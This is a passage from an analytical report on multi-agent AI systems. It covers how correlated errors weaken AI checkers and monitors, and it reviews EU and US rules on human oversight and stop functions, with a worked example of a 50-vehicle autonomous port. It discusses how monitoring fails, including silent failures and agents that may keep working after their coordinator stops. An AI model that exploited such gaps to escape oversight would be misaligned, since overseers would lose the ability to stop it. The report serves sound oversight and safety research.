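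Different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Begin and colleagues attributed much of the correlation to a late stage of training that steers models towards answers people prefer. In a 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. They tested only questions with two possible answers, many of which involve common misconceptions, so the correlation may be lower in other work.

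An AI that checks another's work is much less effective if the two tend to make the same errors. Suppose a worker gets 10 per cent of two-choice questions wrong and a checker with the same error rate answers them again. The chance that both are wrong on a given question is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9, where ρ is the correlation between their errors.

| Checker | Correlation | Both wrong | Worker's errors caught |
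|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| A different model | 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| A copy of the same model | 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |

A checker can do better if it tests the answer, for example by running the code, instead of giving a second opinion.

Copies of a model often fail together because the same cases are hard for all of them. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), shared difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate for independent agents. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that adding agents or using more varied prompts cannot remove an error that all the agents share.

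More capable models may be less independent, even if different companies make them. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. After removing the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between price and value, they found that the remaining behaviour was more similar in pairs of more capable models. Having the same maker made no significant difference. Seven models give only 21 pairs, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which errors were also more correlated among more capable models.

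Agreement among agents helps when they are right. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, adding more agents that used the same model kept the price closer to the true value. But when every agent read comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, a market made up entirely of agents that used this model had five to seven times the baseline error.

Agents may become even less independent if they see one another's answers. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, passed invented loan applications along a chain of four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate. Small models agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected 20 per cent of errors. Models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected less than 0.1 per cent of errors.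 These are older open models, so newer ones may behave differently. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) similarly reports that chains and debates often increased the correlation between agents compared with separate answers.

A checker should therefore reach its own verdict before seeing any others. Separate verdicts still need a competent judge to combine them. When Bajaj and colleagues had four small models assess each application separately and a fifth decide, the system approved about 98 per cent of applications, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores.

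### Effect on the premises

This is especially strong evidence against D1, because agents that run the same model make many of the same mistakes, and using different models removes only part of the overlap. D3 holds for teams with clear responsibilities, but not for the coding teams whose members had to claim their own tasks. The case of the faulty coordinator supports the worry behind D4, although one agent's error can also spread to all the others in a chain of agents with equal authority.

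The planning tasks support C1, since a single agent with all the information beat every team. The coding teams with assigned tasks give some support to C2. C3 is true of a single agent that does everything, because a person can stop it with one command. It is less clearly true of a coordinator, because the agents it has already started may keep working after it stops.

The silent failures weaken H2, because a human cannot respond to a failure that nobody detects. The experiments do not test H3 or H4, since none of them included a human who could stop the agents.

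## What the law requires of stop functions and human oversight

The experiments on language-model teams included no human who could stop the agents, but European law will require one for some AI systems. The main rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 does not yet apply, and driverless cars, aircraft and warehouse robots fall mainly under other laws.

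### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The company that uses the system assigns people to this task. "As appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable them to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
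- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state.

The last two powers cover most of the overrides in the earlier cases. A button that only cuts the power is not enough if the machine is dangerous without power. But Article 14 does not define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching one. It also gives the power to interrupt only to the assigned overseers, so it does not entitle a passenger or a firefighter to a stop button.

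### When it applies, and to which infrastructure

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

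Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

For critical infrastructure, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the Act narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft, lists three conditions that must all hold:

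1. The AI is a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
2. It serves critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
3. A government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity".

The same program can therefore be high-risk at a large utility and unregulated at a small one. Many of the plants that disconnected in Spain might fall outside the rule for this reason. Their relays would fall outside it regardless of the plants' size, because they did not use AI.

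The requirement of a direct link to harm also excludes some systems that could contribute to a blackout. The European Commission's draft examples include an AI that forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision. The Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability but does not class it as high-risk, because the link to harm is indirect. The Iberian blackout arose from indirect links of this kind. The draft does class an AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic as high-risk.

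### Machines that work together or have a remote supervisor

The 2026 amendment also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery, to avoid overlap with the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the wording reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Similarly, future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's requirements into account.

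The Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. The safety requirements in its Annex III are more specific than those in Article 14. A machine generally needs an emergency stop that halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The stop command must stay in force until somebody deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. A maker may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk.

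If machines are designed to work together, the stop controls on one must also be able to stop related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. Other equipment in the system can keep running.

The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, requires an emergency stop that takes precedence over the robot's other controls. ISO 13850, which covers emergency stops in general, defines a device's "span of control" as the machinery it halts. A designer can divide a large installation into several spans if stopping everything would create further hazards.

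The Machinery Regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless trucks in a warehouse. Where relevant, these machines need a "supervisory function" that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts them to danger. The supervisor may use it only to stop a machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, the areas where the machine moves and works, and the machine's protective devices are working.

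Two further requirements affect how designers can distribute control:

- **Safety functions stay on the machine.** The machine's control system must perform them itself, even while it is carrying out a remote order. A central program cannot be the only thing that prevents a collision.
- **No supervision, no operation.** If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. As with robotaxis that stop when they lose contact, this can make the supervisory function a single point of failure for the fleet.

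The regulation also bars changes to a machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. Bob's car, which learned to tailgate, would break this rule if it counted as machinery.

### Guidance and rules in the United States

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as those at a dam or water treatment plant. The document is guidance for owners of critical infrastructure and is not legally binding. Its four principles are to understand AI, assess whether a particular use justifies the risk, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

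CISA and its partner agencies warn that AI can raise false alarms, which distract operators and may cause further human error. If each of 50 machines raises one false alarm every two hours, their supervisor gets one about every two and a half minutes. The agencies also warn that operators who rely on AI may overlook dangers that the AI misses, and may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. Bainbridge described the same loss of skill in 1983. The agencies' recommendations include training staff.

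California's rules for driverless cars give more power to people at the scene. First responders can override a car manually, and local emergency officials can close an area. The company must send the order to its fleet within two minutes of a closure, but a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to get out. Officials also have to be able to reach the company, which was difficult during the San Francisco blackout.

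California does not appear to require that remote staff be able to brake a car, since Waymo operates there with remote assistants who only give advice. But the state can bar a fleet from some or all roads, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways.

### A port with 50 vehicles

Suppose 50 autonomous vehicles carry containers around a fenced terminal in the EU. One program assigns their trips and routes, and one supervisor sits in a control room. The vehicles are new enough for the Machinery Regulation to apply.

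Article 14 probably does not apply directly, because ports are not on the list of critical infrastructure and traffic inside a fenced terminal is unlikely to count as road traffic. The coordinator could still come under the equivalent machinery rules due in 2028 if it is a safety component. The amended definition includes any component whose failure endangers people, so it probably covers a program that keeps two vehicles out of the same lane, but probably not one that only shortens trips.

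| Event | Who or what must be able to stop the machines | What must stop | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker steps into a lane | The vehicle's own sensors, unless the port relies on fences to keep people out | That vehicle | The other 49 |
| A container slips on one vehicle | The remote supervisor | That vehicle | Vehicles that can avoid it |
| A crane's load swings towards a worker | Anyone at the crane's emergency stop | The crane, and related equipment that would be dangerous | The rest of the terminal |
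| The supervisory function fails | The vehicles' own control systems | All 50 vehicles | Cranes and other equipment with separate controls, if safe |

The regulation does not require a single button that stops all 50 vehicles. Without one, a supervisor who spent 20 seconds finding and checking each vehicle before stopping it would need almost 17 minutes to stop the whole fleet. Read literally, the regulation allows a remote stop only when the supervisor can see the machine concerned, so a fleet-wide stop command might require a view of all 50 working areas. This condition makes sense for starting or moving a vehicle but is hard to justify for stopping one.

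A worker beside a moving vehicle may not have a right to a stop button either. The section on emergency stops does not apply to a machine's driving, and the rules on braking give the controls to a driver, but these vehicles have no driver on board. Many makers of warehouse robots fit a button anyway, and a port would be wise to insist on one. The exception for driving also makes it unclear whether the crane's emergency stop must halt a vehicle driving underneath.

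When the supervisory function fails, the vehicles must stop operating, but the regulation does not specify how soon or where. It does require that a lost connection not create a hazard, so the port should let each vehicle clear junctions and emergency routes before it stops. The port could also divide the fleet between two independent supervisory systems, so that one failure stops only 25 vehicles.

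### How many machines, and who decides

Neither Article 14 nor the Machinery Regulation's section on supervision limits how many machines one person may oversee. The regulation comes closest by requiring designers to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. An inspector could use this requirement to reject an overloaded control room, but a company could also argue that more autonomous machines need less attention. Requiring companies to test how quickly people respond to a surge in requests, like the one in San Francisco, would be more useful than setting a fixed ratio of machines to people, which would not allow for such surges.

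The European rules neither prohibit nor favour central control. The port's coordinator may choose every route as long as each vehicle keeps its own safety functions, which in practice is hybrid control. California's order to leave an area also depends on the company being able to reach its whole fleet while the cars drive themselves. The agencies' guidance mentions centralisation mainly as a security risk, because an attacker who steals centrally collected operating data can plan a more precise attack.

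The EU's test for safety components may leave some powerful coordinators unregulated. In the Commission's draft examples, a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk, partly because the pipeline's safety systems work independently of it. A port could similarly argue that a bad route from its coordinator endangers nobody because the vehicles stop for obstacles by themselves. But the coordinator could still send all 50 vehicles into an ambulance's path.

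### Can required oversight be nominal?

Critics of Article 14 object that it relies on human oversight without good evidence that such oversight works. Melanie Fink's analysis, reported in humanxai (2026), finds that limited attention and automation bias make human oversight less effective. A company could nominally comply by seating somebody in front of 50 video feeds and a stop button. If an accident followed, that person might get the blame for missing something nobody could reasonably have noticed.

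According to regulators, a stop button alone does not satisfy the law. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and the overseers must be able to understand the system and know about automation bias. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, covers Article 14 in a separate document, the *Human oversight guideline*.

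This answer is only partly convincing, because knowing about a bias does not remove it, and a trained supervisor still cannot watch 50 places at once. The AI Act goes further for one use, remote biometric identification, where it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such requirement for routing a fleet, where checking every decision twice would usually be too slow.

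The Machinery Regulation deals with this better because it allows emergency stops only as a backup to other protection. The vehicle therefore has to detect the worker in its lane even if the supervisor is looking elsewhere. That makes an inattentive supervisor less dangerous, but it does not help with hazards that the vehicle's sensors miss, which is where the port most needs a human.

### Effect on the premises

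Laws are weaker evidence than accidents or experiments because they show what legislators thought necessary. Article 14 assumes H1, since it targets risks that remain after a system has met the other requirements. The rules require designers to bring about H2 through alerts and a clear view of the machines. They do less to secure H3, because Article 14 sets no deadline for a stop. H4 is conditional in both European laws, which require stops to be safe and sometimes exempt a machine from having an emergency stop.

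The requirement for safety functions on each machine is consistent with D2 and D4, because a vehicle can act on its own fresh measurements and limit the damage from a bad central order. The rule against operating without supervision works against D1, since one failure can stop every vehicle. The laws require the ability to stop dangerous machines, whoever plans their work, so they do not support the claim in C3 that one decision-maker is easier to test and stop.
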